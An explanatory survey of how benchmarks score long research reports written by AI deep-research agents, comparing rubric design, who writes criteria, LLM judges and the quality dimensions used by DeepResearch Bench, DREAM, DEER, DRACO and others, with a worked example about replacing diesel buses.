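# Judging long research reports written by AI: the criteria benchmarks use and where they overlap

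## How a benchmark turns a research report into a score

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a user's question, searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched a well-known example on 2 February 2025, promising in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it would work through hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes and write at the level of a research analyst. Google, Anthropic, Moonshot, Alibaba and others now offer similar agents. People use them for market analyses, policy briefs, literature reviews and practical decisions.

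A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does the research and writes the report. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the work into four parts: breaking the question into smaller queries, finding and filtering pages, keeping track of what has been found, and writing the answer. The model uses the results of one search to decide what to search for next, whereas ordinary retrieval-augmented generation follows a fixed routine of fetching passages from an existing index and answering from them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, put the length of the reports at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

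To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are sets of standard tasks with a method of scoring. Scoring is easy when a task has one answer, such as the number of grandmaster accounts that chess.com reported closing in a given year, but a request for a report has no such answer. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for these agents, calls it "almost impossible" to establish a standard answer to a complex research query. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that two experts who receive the same query will write different reports, which may be equally good.

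*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents asked to assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One projected total demand under three scenarios and tested how far the result depended on its assumptions. The other split older consumers by age, income and living arrangement and looked for business opportunities in each group. Both reports answer the request, and a reader could reasonably want either.

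Professional analysts differ in the same way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and listed the analytical questions that recur within each type. In the median type, an average report addressed 54% of them. The reports within a type covered different companies, so some of the variation comes from the subject rather than the analyst. Still, when the researchers graded AI reports only on the questions that one expert report had addressed, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points and the ranking of the ten agents changed, with a correlation of 0.60 between the new and old rankings (1 would mean the same order).

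Most benchmarks grade the report itself. *Characterizing Deep Research* instead defines deep research by the breadth of the search and the reasoning it requires, and its benchmark scores only the key claims that an agent uncovers. This makes scoring more objective but leaves out much of what the user receives.

### From criteria to a total: a worked example

Because a research report has no single right answer, graders split quality into parts. A dimension is a named aspect of quality, such as readability. A criterion is one concrete requirement within a dimension. A rubric is the full list of criteria for a report, often with weights, although many papers also call a single criterion a "rubric".

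Suppose a town council asks an agent whether to replace its 30 diesel buses with battery-electric ones by 2032. The table shows a small invented rubric for the report. It follows the scheme of Sharma and colleagues, who give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5. Errors have negative weights, so a report loses points for making them. A satisfied criterion earns its full weight, a partly satisfied one earns half, and an unsatisfied one earns nothing.

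| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends replacing the buses, keeping them or mixing the two | Task compliance | +5 | Satisfied | 5 |
| Gives the cost of chargers at the depot | Task compliance | +4 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Compares lifetime costs under stated fuel and electricity prices | Analytical depth | +4 | Partly satisfied | 2 |
| Sets out the costs in a readable table | Presentation quality | +2 | Satisfied | 2 |
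| Supports driving ranges with data from operators of such buses | Source quality | +3 | Satisfied | 3 |
| Presents a closed government grant as still open | Source quality | −2 | Satisfied (the error is there) | −2 |

The total is the sum of the points divided by the sum of the positive weights. In symbols, with weight *w* and verdict *m* for each criterion *i*:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} = \frac{10}{18} \approx 56\%$$

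The same division within each dimension gives 56% for task compliance, 50% for analytical depth, 100% for presentation quality and 33% for source quality. A benchmark that averaged these four figures equally would give the same bus report 60% overall instead of 56%. One that allowed only yes or no, and counted "partly satisfied" as no, would give it 44%.

The total also doesn't show which criteria a report failed. Sharma and colleagues treat criteria with weights of 4 and 5 as mandatory, so a report that doesn't meet them is inadequate. The bus report leaves out the chargers, a mandatory item, and still scores more than half. Sharma and colleagues warn that a score of 60% can mean either a dangerous gap or a sound report that lacks polish.

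Most of these techniques are older than deep-research agents. The Pyramid method, which Wang and colleagues count among the forerunners of RubricAtlas, grades a summary by its pieces of content and gives more weight to those that appear in more reference summaries. Assessors at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, divided the facts in an answer into "vital" and "okay". Later researchers split long answers into single claims and checked each one. Methods for grading citations, the use of language models as graders, and the large-scale collection of human preferences between two answers followed in 2023. The first benchmarks for deep-research reports appeared in 2025 and borrowed from all of these methods. *DeepResearchGym* (May 2025) took its clarity and insightfulness dimensions from earlier work on long texts.

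### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious choice to write the criteria, but the work takes a lot of time. For ResearchRubrics, one person drafted each task and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria. Their experts had strong science backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in the subject of each task.

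A language model can write criteria for a new task in moments, and Du and colleagues rely on one. The objection is that this is circular, because models' reports are then judged by another model's idea of a good report. Many benchmarks compromise by using both a model and experts. For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 draft a checklist for each task, and experts then reviewed every item. Critics of this arrangement, including Sharma and colleagues, suspect that reviewers stay too close to the draft.

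There is some evidence that grading criteria work less well after a model rewords them. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase their expert criteria, agreement between human and automatic graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Because the model started with good criteria, this experiment doesn't show how well a model writes them from scratch.

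Search tools seem to help models write better criteria. Ben Avraham and colleagues asked people to rate criteria for relevance, clarity and verifiability. Criteria that test for key information averaged 0.79 out of 1 when a language model alone wrote them, 0.83 when an agent did, and 0.92 when the agent could also search. Most of the gain from search was in verifiability, presumably because a model that has looked up current facts can write precise criteria about them. The comparison did not include criteria written by experts.

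Other benchmarks derive their criteria from existing texts. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) had a language model extract criteria from published expert reports, which specialists then spent more than 400 hours correcting. An early check graded each source report against the criteria extracted from it. If the report scored below 90% on information or analysis, the model had probably invented something and had to start again. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process by building trees of related topics from Wikipedia. It produced 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task, compared with about 26 in ResearchRubrics.

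### Fixed criteria, task-specific criteria and reference reports

Fixed criteria, which are the same for every task, suit qualities that depend little on the topic. For example, LiveResearchBench has a standard ten-item checklist for presentation, which includes whether every entry in the reference list has a matching citation in the text. The content a report should cover depends on the request, so benchmarks usually judge coverage with task-specific criteria. RubricAtlas falls between the two, with one set of criteria for each type of report. For instance, any study of an oil producer must compare the firm with named competitors, not just with an industry average. Shared criteria make related tasks comparable, but they can't account for what a particular user wants.

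Benchmarks also differ in how much of the expected answer their criteria state. Li and colleagues reject a criterion such as "gave reasons for labor loss", because a judge that lacks the correct reasons will accept wrong ones. Their criterion names the cause, a mismatch in the structure of jobs, so a report with a different but defensible explanation fails. In RubricAtlas, Wang and colleagues specify what to analyse but not what to conclude. Reports can then pass with different conclusions, including false ones, so they assess the validity of arguments separately.

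Some benchmarks compare each report with a reference report. Du and colleagues introduced one because language models that graded reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. Their references came from Google's Gemini agent as of April 2025. The Chinese company Meituan used the benchmark to evaluate its own agent in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), with a newer judge but the same references. Keeping the references unchanged keeps scores comparable over time, but the scores then depend on the strengths and omissions of an agent that Google has since replaced. Most of the six earlier evaluation methods that *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) compares need no reference.

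### Pointwise or pairwise, yes/no or a scale

A judge can score one report by itself, which is called pointwise grading, or choose the better of two, which is called pairwise grading. Wu and colleagues use both. A judge can check whether a spending estimate states its assumptions by reading one report, but has to compare two reports to decide whether a scenario model is more valuable than a breakdown by consumer group. Pairwise grading alone does not show whether the winner is any good. It is also laborious, since nine reports on one task make 36 pairs and the judge has to compare each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a report for its position.

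The extra work of comparing reports in pairs can improve grading. Wu and colleagues tested whether graders noticed 119 deliberate revisions whose effect on quality people had confirmed. Their method, which combines pairwise comparison with evidence checks, scored 64.2% on a measure that gives equal weight to each possible verdict, while pointwise scoring of the same dimensions scored 37.8%. The evidence checks may account for some of the difference.

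There is clearer evidence on whether to use yes/no verdicts or a scale. For LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues first tried a single rating from 0 to 10, and agreement with people stayed below 60% even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. The models formed a favourable overall impression and then missed errors. In ResearchRubrics, agreement with human verdicts was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels. Part of that gap arises because chance agreement is lower with three options than with two. The three agents ranked in the same order either way. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) still uses a 0-to-10 scale, but the judge applies it to one criterion at a time, with instructions that describe each band of scores and call for conservative scoring.

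Benchmarks combine these options quite freely:

| Benchmark | Who writes the criteria | Fixed or task-specific | Reference report | Form of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues | Language model | Task-specific, within four fixed dimensions | Yes | Scores for the report and the reference on each criterion |
| LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 and experts for coverage | Task-specific for coverage, otherwise fixed | For depth only | Yes/no, error counts; pairwise for depth |
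| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | Experts | Task-specific | No | Three levels or yes/no |
| DREAM, Ben Avraham and colleagues | Agent with search for coverage and reasoning | Both | No | Yes/no for coverage, scores elsewhere |
| DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues | Language model and experts | Task-specific | Only as a source of criteria | Yes/no |
| RubricAtlas, Wang and colleagues | Language models, with checks by the researchers | One set per type of report | Only as a source of criteria | Yes/no |
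| CompareDR, Wu and colleagues | Language model and human reviewers | Task-specific | No | Five levels, pointwise and pairwise |

### Human or LLM judge

All seven benchmarks in the table use an LLM judge, a language model that does the grading, because there is so much to grade. Evaluating just three agents on 2,593 criteria requires 7,779 verdicts on very long texts, and developers want to repeat this with every new version. Benchmarks mostly use human graders to check the LLM judges. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees to score reports on 50 tasks, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) collects human scores from 0 to 10 solely to test LLM judges.

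The score also depends on which model does the judging. In a pilot study for LiveResearchBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the preferences of human experts, GPT-5 came second, and Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts poorly and inconsistently. LiveResearchBench therefore averages the scores given by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

Averaging scores does not help when both judges lack the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues cite a medical criterion that requires an answer to describe common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge without medical knowledge can check whether an answer lists causes, but not whether they are correct. The problem is worse for deep-research tasks, which often concern events after the judge's training. Ben Avraham and colleagues conclude that a judge needs abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, including web search. For some dimensions, their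 judge is an agent that looks things up.

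## Choosing the criteria: four groups and the labels that benchmarks give them

A judge needs criteria before it can grade the bus report. Benchmarks use many names for these criteria. Du and colleagues score "comprehensiveness", Wu and colleagues "responsiveness", and DeepResearchGym "report relevance". Some of these names overlap in meaning, while others look alike but mean different things. In February 2026, Ben Avraham and colleagues proposed a common scheme, as part of DREAM, that sorts criteria into task compliance, analytical depth, presentation quality and source quality.

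### What each group contains

Task compliance is how far a report does what the user asked. It includes meeting explicit constraints, such as a format, a scope or a requested comparison, and the implicit expectation that the report will cover the subject fully. For example, a report on electric buses is incomplete without the cost of chargers, even though the town council did not ask for it.

Analytical depth is the quality of a report's reasoning, which includes logical argument, causal explanation and critical evaluation of evidence. A report that only lists the prices of buses, diesel and electricity has little depth. It would have more if it also showed which fleet would cost less over its lifetime and explained why.

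Presentation quality is how well the report communicates its findings, from the clarity of its sentences to the order of its sections. Ben Avraham and colleagues define it independently of correctness and depth, so a clear, well-organized report can score well on it even if its figures are wrong.

Source quality is the reliability of the evidence behind the claims. The definition covers whether the cited pages support the claims and whether the claims are true, regardless of their citations. A fuller description in the paper's appendix also includes the credibility of the evidence, which involves how trustworthy the publishers are.

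### How models derived the groups

The scheme comes from four existing benchmarks, DeepResearchGym, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchRubrics and LiveResearchBench. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 read the documentation, grading prompts, rubrics and source code of each benchmark separately. They extracted 48 criteria in total, each with a short description. These must be types of criteria rather than single requirements, since ResearchRubrics alone has far more than 48 requirements.

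A single model then clustered the 48 criteria by meaning. The researchers imposed one rule, that every cluster had to contain criteria from more than one benchmark. Without it, the model might have reproduced each benchmark's own divisions. As a check, the researchers turned the criteria into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and plotted them. Criteria from the same group tended to lie close together. (The main text of the paper describes the embeddings as the basis of the clustering, but the detailed account in the appendix has them only as this later check.)

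The plot is weak evidence for the grouping because the model had already sorted the criteria by similarity of meaning, which is also what the embeddings measure. Their agreement suggests that the groups are coherent, but not that four is the right number or that the groups cover everything a reader cares about.

If only one benchmark tests for something, the rule about several benchmarks also forces the model to group it with other criteria or leave it out. Ben Avraham and colleagues do not report losing any criteria this way, but the method favours common criteria over important ones. Four benchmarks are also a small sample, all from 2025, and the scheme lacks anything that all four omit.

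A better test is whether people who start from different material end up with similar groups. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, started from 80 published standards for academic and professional reports. Six of their seven dimensions fit the four groups reasonably well, but the seventh, ethics, does not. *DRACO* (2026) comes from the search company Perplexity, whose experts wrote criteria for requests based on those of real users. It also has four groups, but they divide the criteria differently. Wu and colleagues have five dimensions but merge two of them, reasoning and synthesis, when they calculate totals. The resulting four match the scheme almost exactly, though this is weaker support because they adapted many criteria from the same earlier benchmarks.

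### The labels side by side

The table sorts the labels of eight benchmarks into the four groups. A dagger marks a label that fits two groups and appears under both. The labels for ResearchRubrics and DeepResearchGym follow the mapping by Ben Avraham and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task compliance | Analytical depth | Presentation quality | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues | Instruction-following; comprehensiveness | Insight/depth | Readability | Citation accuracy; effective citations |
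| DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues | Information recall† | Analysis | Presentation | Information recall† |
| ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues | Explicit requirements; implicit requirements; instruction following | Synthesis of information | Communication quality | Use of references |
| LiveResearchBench, Wang and colleagues | Coverage and comprehensiveness | Analysis depth; factual and logical consistency† | Presentation and organization† | Citation association; citation accuracy; factual and logical consistency†; presentation and organization† |
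| DeepResearchGym | Report relevance | Insightfulness | Clarity | Retrieval faithfulness |
| *DRACO* | Factual accuracy†; breadth and depth of analysis† | Breadth and depth of analysis† | Presentation quality | Citation quality; factual accuracy† |
| DEER, Han and colleagues | Request fulfillment; information sufficiency† | Analytical soundness | Structural coherence; format and style | Information integrity; information sufficiency† |
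| CompareDR, Wu and colleagues | Responsiveness | Reasoning; synthesis | Readability | Evidence |

In LiveResearchBench, six of the ten questions on presentation concern citations. They test tidiness, such as whether the numbering has gaps and whether the citation style is consistent. A report can pass all six while citing pages that contradict it, so a high presentation score is weak evidence that the sources support the report.

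For "factual and logical consistency", the judge looks for contradictions within the report. It would detect two different prices for the same vehicle in the bus report, but not the same wrong price repeated throughout. The label suggests a check against the outside world, though, and Ben Avraham and colleagues file the criterion under source quality.

"Factual accuracy" and "information recall" each fall into more than one group for another reason. Their criteria typically name a fact that the report should contain and state correctly, so a report can fail by omitting the fact, which is a coverage problem, or by getting it wrong.

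Merging labels can also hide useful differences. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) restates DeepResearch Bench's definition of instruction-following as keeping closely to the topic and answering the questions directly. DeepResearch Bench treats comprehensiveness as a separate dimension, whereas the four-group scheme puts both under task compliance. In the results of Du and colleagues, the four deep-research agents are only 3 points apart on instruction-following but more than 10 apart on comprehensiveness. Within task compliance, then, the agents differed mainly in how much they covered. Graders who use the four groups would benefit from recording the two separately.

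### DEER: seven dimensions from professional standards

Han and colleagues, most of them at LG AI Research, wanted criteria that experts would recognise, so they drew on 80 standards from 20 fields, including rules for reporting clinical trials, company accounts and historical research. A panel of experts merged the requirements into five dimensions of report quality. The researchers then added two dimensions for the use of outside information, which matters especially for agents that search the web. Ten independent experts reviewed the resulting criteria and voted pass or fail on each part.

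| Dimension | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|
| Request fulfillment | Completeness, scope, helpfulness |
| Analytical soundness | Quantification, reasoning |
| Structural coherence | Introduction, body, conclusion, section |
| Format and style | Report format, writing quality, paragraph quality, readability |
| Ethics and compliance | Sensitive handling, safety and impact, perspective balance |
| Information sufficiency | Evidence coverage, claim amount, citation amount, reference amount |
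| Information integrity | Claim factuality, citation support, reference support, reference quality, reference diversity |

The first five dimensions contain 101 items, which an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10. Of these, 66 measure whether a required element is present wherever it should be, and 35 measure how well the report handles it. The items are the same for all 50 tasks, so a developer can see that an agent is weak on, say, conclusions across tasks. Experts also wrote guidance for each task on what a good answer must contain. The two information dimensions have no items because separate software checks the claims and calculates the scores.

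This scheme is usefully more specific than the four groups. "Scope", for example, covers whether a report states what it includes and excludes, gives its assumptions, and keeps to them. For the bus report, this could mean stating whether the costs include a new electricity connection for the depot. Deep-research agents did particularly badly on scope, a weakness that a single score for task compliance would hide.

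Some of the boundaries between groups are debatable. Structural coherence seems to belong under presentation, but it also includes items on whether the body develops the argument set out in the introduction and whether the conclusion avoids new claims. A report with neat headings can still fail these items because its reasoning is muddled.

The number of dimensions also affects the total score. DEER's overall score is the average of its seven dimensions, weighted equally, so structure and style together count for two-sevenths and request fulfillment for one-seventh. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 6.49 out of 10 by this method. Leaving out ethics and averaging the same results within each of the four groups, then across the groups, lowers the score to 5.99, because the agent did better on style and ethics than on meeting the request.

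### DRACO: breadth joined with depth

Perplexity began with 1,000 difficult requests that users had sent to its own deep-research agent in September and October 2025. Language models removed personal details, made the requests more specific and filtered them, and the researchers kept 100. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, then developed the criteria with help from a language model. Each task has 39.3 criteria on average, along four axes:

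| Axis | What it covers | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Checkable claims that the report must state correctly | 20.5 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | Synthesis across sources, trade-offs, practical guidance | 8.6 |
| Presentation quality | Precise terms, structure, readability, objective tone | 5.6 |
| Citation quality | Citations to primary sources | 4.8 |

DRACO has no separate axis for doing what the user asked. Completeness officially belongs to breadth and depth, but the accuracy criteria also test much of it, because a report must include a fact to state it correctly. In CompareDR, 61% of the criteria come under responsiveness. More than half of the criteria in each benchmark therefore do largely the same job, checking for expected content, but they are labelled accuracy in DRACO and responsiveness in CompareDR. A short report with no mistakes could still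 score badly on accuracy in DRACO because it leaves out expected facts.

The bus report shows how much the division matters. Here are its six criteria again, sorted in three ways:

| Criterion | Four groups | *DRACO* | DEER, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a course of action | Task compliance | Breadth and depth | Request fulfillment |
| Gives the cost of chargers | Task compliance | Factual accuracy | Request fulfillment |
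| Compares lifetime costs | Analytical depth | Breadth and depth | Analytical soundness |
| Sets out the costs in a readable table | Presentation quality | Presentation quality | Format and style |
| Supports driving ranges with operators' data | Source quality | Citation quality | Information integrity |
| Presents a closed grant as open | Source quality | Factual accuracy | Information integrity |

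With the four groups, the report's lowest score was 33%, for source quality. Sorting the same verdicts by DRACO's axes, with the same weights, gives 78% for breadth and depth, 100% for citation quality and −50% for factual accuracy. The weighted total is the same, but the agent seems to need better sources when judged by the four groups, and better factual accuracy, with no problem in its citations, when judged by DRACO's axes.

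It seems better to score breadth and depth separately. The results of Du and colleagues give some support for joining them, since their four agents rank in the same order on comprehensiveness and on depth. But Wang and colleagues found a clearer separation in LiveResearchBench. Grok-4 Heavy had the best coverage of 17 systems, at 89.3%, but barely beat Open Deep Research on depth, which had only 65.3% coverage. A joint score would not show that Grok-4 Heavy collects a lot and analyses little.

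Perplexity's own agent came first on the benchmark, which calls for some caution because the company also chose the tasks and criteria. But the experts had to revise any task on which that agent scored above 90%, and they revised about 45% of the tasks for this reason. These revisions should have made the benchmark harder for Perplexity's agent in particular.

### Balance, harm and cost

These schemes differ in where they place balance. *DRACO* includes an objective tone under presentation. Han and colleagues put fair treatment of opposing views under ethics, while Ben Avraham and colleagues mention synthesis across several perspectives under analytical depth. In one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, people score "bias checking" separately from logical structure and presentation.

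Tone is the least informative of these, because the bus report could use neutral language and still leave out the case for keeping the diesel buses. A grader with only four groups can catch this omission by adding a criterion for analytical depth, such as "weighs the strongest argument against its recommendation".

Harm is harder to fit into the four groups. A medical report could answer the question, argue clearly and cite real studies, and still recommend something dangerous to the particular patient. DRACO handles such cases with heavy negative weights within its four axes. DEER scores ethics as a separate dimension, but it is only one of seven that are averaged, so a drop in a report's ethics score from 10 to 1 would lower the overall score by only about 1.3 points.

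The ethics dimension also did little to distinguish the 16 systems that Han and colleagues tested. Scores ranged from 7.06 to 8.11 on ethics and from 1.05 to 7.14 on information integrity. The narrow range on ethics may be due to the tasks, which derive from difficult exam questions. A question such as when a certain algorithm converges leaves little room for ethical failure. The dimension could matter far more for questions about medicine or politics.

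*DRACO* reports the time and tokens an agent uses separately from its quality scores, which makes sense because they are properties of the agent rather than the report. Someone choosing an agent needs this information as well as the scores, but someone deciding whether to trust a finished report doesn't need it.

### Scoring the research process

Unlike most benchmarks, *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) scores the research process separately, and this score counts for a third of the total. The other two-thirds come from the quality of the report and the share of its checkable claims that are correct. The benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of which include files such as images or spreadsheets, and tests 13 systems.

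To score the process, a language model first divides the agent's log into steps, such as a search, an interim conclusion or a correction, and extracts the main findings. The judge then rates five aspects of the research:

- the breadth of the search
- the depth of the analysis along the way
- whether the agent refined its conclusions as evidence came in
- how critically it treated its sources
- how well it avoided repeated or useless steps

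For three further measures of the link between the research and the report, the judge checks whether the main findings in the log appear in the report, whether the report's conclusions can be traced back to the log, and whether the agent noticed and resolved conflicts between sources. The published process scores are the average of the two sets of measures.

Tracing conclusions back to the research was the weakest part of this link. On the 70 text-only tasks, the systems scored between 36.8 and 63.3 out of 100 for it, and every system scored higher for carrying its findings into the report. Agents seem to report most of what they find and then add conclusions that their research does not clearly support. But some of the gap may be due to incomplete logs. Du and colleagues judge only the output of commercial agents because those agents' reasoning and searches are not transparent. MiroMind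 presumably has fuller logs for its own systems, one of which ranked first.

Systems that do good research also tend to produce good reports. The three with the best process scores also have the best averages on the other two measures. The relationship is weaker lower in the ranking. Kimi and Manus both scored 64.2 for process, but Kimi averaged 70.6 on the other two measures and Manus 64.0. Kimi scored higher for report quality (75.7 against 55.4), while Manus scored higher for correct claims (72.6 against 65.4). A process score can help a developer find where an agent goes wrong, but it can't replace checks on the report itself.

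## Checking whether the report does what was asked

A grader needs separate checks for whether a report follows instructions, covers what the reader needs and stays on the subject, because a report can fail one of these and pass the others. Suppose the town council had also told the agent to write no more than ten pages and to leave out hydrogen buses. A report could obey both instructions but omit the cost of the chargers. Another could cover the chargers, the retraining of mechanics and the resale value of the old buses, but run to forty pages. A third could meet every requirement but add a chapter on the history of trams.

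### Instructions, coverage and relevance

Instructions are the easiest to check because the grader can take them straight from the request. ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) divides them into two categories. "Explicit requirements" are the points the user wants the report to address. For example, a request to compare two products and recommend one calls for both a comparison and a recommendation. "Instruction following" covers constraints, such as a format or a topic to avoid. A separate category, "implicit requirements", covers what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the cost of chargers in the bus report.

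Du and colleagues also score instruction-following and coverage separately, while Ben Avraham and colleagues put both under task compliance. Deep-research agents differed from one another mainly in coverage. GPT-4.1, an ordinary language model with a search tool, also trailed OpenAI's deep-research agent much more in coverage than in following instructions. On a scale where 50 means as good as the reference report, GPT-4.1 scored 42.3 for instruction-following and 29.4 for comprehensiveness, while the agent scored 49.3 and 46.9.

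Du and colleagues' results also suggest that the dimensions are partly independent. OpenAI's agent beat Google's on instruction-following but lost on the other three dimensions. It won by only 0.09 points, though, so the gap in GPT-4.1's scores is more convincing evidence.

Benchmarks rarely score relevance separately. DeepResearchGym has a dimension called "report relevance", but Ben Avraham and colleagues describe it as mostly about coverage. ResearchRubrics includes negative criteria for off-topic passages.

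A checklist of expected content is unlikely to catch a digression unless it includes a criterion that penalizes one. For RubricAtlas, Wang and colleagues added 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports and graded them again. Completeness scores changed by about one point, which was within the margin of error. The researchers wanted to know whether padding earns points, and they found no clear sign that it does. But the padding wasn't penalized either, even though it would waste a reader's time. A grader of the bus report could add a criterion such as "spends more than half a page on matters that don't affect the choice of bus", with a weight of −2.

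### What agents leave out

Sharma and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that three agents failed in 2025 came from each category in an average task. Implicit requirements and synthesis of information together accounted for 45–50% of the failures, and explicit requirements for less than 20%. A large category can produce many failures even if agents do fairly well on it, so these shares are not failure rates. But explicit and implicit requirements are the two largest categories, so the difference between them probably reflects a real weakness on implicit requirements.

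Most of the implicit criteria that the agents failed were optional, meaning that a report could be adequate without them. The agents tended to include the essential unstated points but miss the ones that make a report good. In the bus report, for example, an agent might include the cost of chargers but leave out the retraining of mechanics.

The best of the three agents, Google's, earned 67.7% of the available points. Scores have risen since then. In September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reported a score of 79.8% for Meituan's agent, 5.6 points more than the best of three commercial agents. Meituan trains its model on research tasks whose criteria, like those in ResearchRubrics, can include implicit requirements and penalties, so familiarity with this kind of grading may explain part of its lead.

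Some requests leave almost everything implicit. Sharma and colleagues label each task by how many important factors the user has left open. In one of their examples, a person wants to change to a career with strong future growth and asks what to consider, but doesn't mention their skills, savings or location. A grader can't derive a list of expected content from the request alone, so the list has to come from another source.

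### Criteria written by experts

ResearchRubrics contains 101 requests, which experts based on ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The requests fall into nine categories, from technical documentation to consumer questions, and each request has 20 to 43 criteria. People who write criteria by hand can cover everyday subjects for which no professional report exists, and can add penalties for mistakes they expect.

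Precisely worded criteria help human and automatic graders agree. Sharma and colleagues got a modest gain with very little work by adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant policy or study. Agreement on yes/no verdicts rose by one to three points out of 100, depending on the agent.

Apart from their cost, the main objection to handwritten criteria is that they reflect what a few people expected at one time. Three experts worked on each task in turn, which should remove careless omissions, but they had no systematic way to find out what other readers would find missing. The criteria also go out of date. A correct report written next year will fail a criterion that names this year's subsidy for electric buses.

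### Criteria taken from published reports

A published expert report shows what a professional thought worth telling real readers. Li and colleagues used such reports to build DeepResearch Bench II, which has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task. The criteria fall under information recall, analysis and presentation. Those under information recall measure coverage.

Agents score poorly on this criterion. Huang and colleagues, who collected results from several benchmarks, list scores of 40.0 out of 100 for OpenAI's agent and 33.1 for Perplexity's. Overall scores on the benchmark are somewhat higher. Meituan's agent, for example, reached 51.4 in September 2026.

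A low recall score can mean that an agent missed essential facts, that the expert included facts another expert would have left out, or that a fact is hard to find anywhere except in the source report. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes how Meituan's researchers guard against the last problem when they build training tasks from review articles. They remove the original article from the search results and look for each required fact in other sources. If they find only partial support, they revise the criterion, and if they find none, they drop it. Benchmarks that use published reports could do the same.

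RubricAtlas avoids depending on one expert by combining many reports of the same type. Wang and colleagues identified 921 analytical questions across 99 types of financial report. Each question has a set of required results, and each result has yes/no checkpoints. For example, one question about oil and gas producers concerns what gives a firm its advantage and whether that advantage can last. It appears in 14 of the 21 reports of that type, and has three required results:

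- the firm's particular capabilities, with figures that a reader can check
- a comparison with named competitors on the same measures
- the conditions that would sustain or erode the advantage

The score for a question is the average of its required results, so a report can't make up for a missing comparison by listing more capabilities. Having more checkpoints doesn't give a question more weight in the total. Questions that a minority of expert reports address count double because the researchers judged them to require more depth. The ten agents scored between 59% and 67% on the common questions and between 42% and 54% on the rarer ones. Similarly, agents in ResearchRubrics mostly missed optional points.

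Wang and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the right content by deleting every passage that answered a chosen question. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Scores for questions whose answers used none of the deleted text changed by only 0.03, about as much as when the judge regraded an unchanged report.

### How much depends on the choice of report

Wang and colleagues found that grading agents only on the questions in the expert report behind each task changed their overall ranking. It also changed which agent came first on 50% of individual tasks.

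Drawing the same number of questions at random, instead of from a single report, changed the leader on 45% of tasks. Most of the instability on individual tasks therefore comes from having fewer questions, and the choice of report adds little. One task is a poor basis for choosing an agent, whatever the source of the criteria.

The choice of report matters more in the ranking across all tasks. Random sets of questions of the same size gave a correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.60 for the source reports. Part of this difference is because a single report contains more of the common questions, on which the agents' scores are closer together. Random sets with the same mix of common and rare questions still averaged 0.74.

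Combining a few reports removes most of the problem. On average, three reports cover 79% of the questions for their type and ten cover 96%. With ten reports, the correlation with the full ranking reaches 0.95. These figures come from selecting among finished criteria, though, so a benchmark that extracted new criteria from one report might get different results. They also come from Chinese financial research, where analysts follow similar conventions. In a less standardised field, it might take more than ten reports to reach the same coverage.

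### Documents that users clicked

*DeepResearchGym* builds on Researchy Questions, an existing set of complex search queries. One of its measures is whether a report covers the content of the documents that users clicked after entering the query. Real users chose these documents, so no expert or model has to guess what they wanted.

Clicks are an indirect sign of need, however, because people click before they have read a page and can only choose from what the search engine shows them. A town official who looks up electric buses might open a manufacturer's page because it comes first and never find the independent study of running costs. Ben Avraham and colleagues also give as a limitation that the method requires a record of past searches, which ties the measure to one set of queries. It would not help with the town council's request unless many people had already searched for something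 very similar.

### Criteria from an agent that searches

An agent with web search can produce a list of expected content for any request. In DREAM, Ben Avraham and colleagues use such an agent to measure what they call Key-Information Coverage. The agent researches the request, picks out the facts that a complete answer needs and turns each into a yes/no question. An LLM judge then answers the questions by checking the report, and the score is the share answered "yes".

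In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that writing criteria is itself a research task, because nobody can specify what a good answer contains without knowing the subject. They say models that write criteria from memory tend to check clarity and coherence but miss knowledge specific to the task. Their system searches for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes before it writes criteria.

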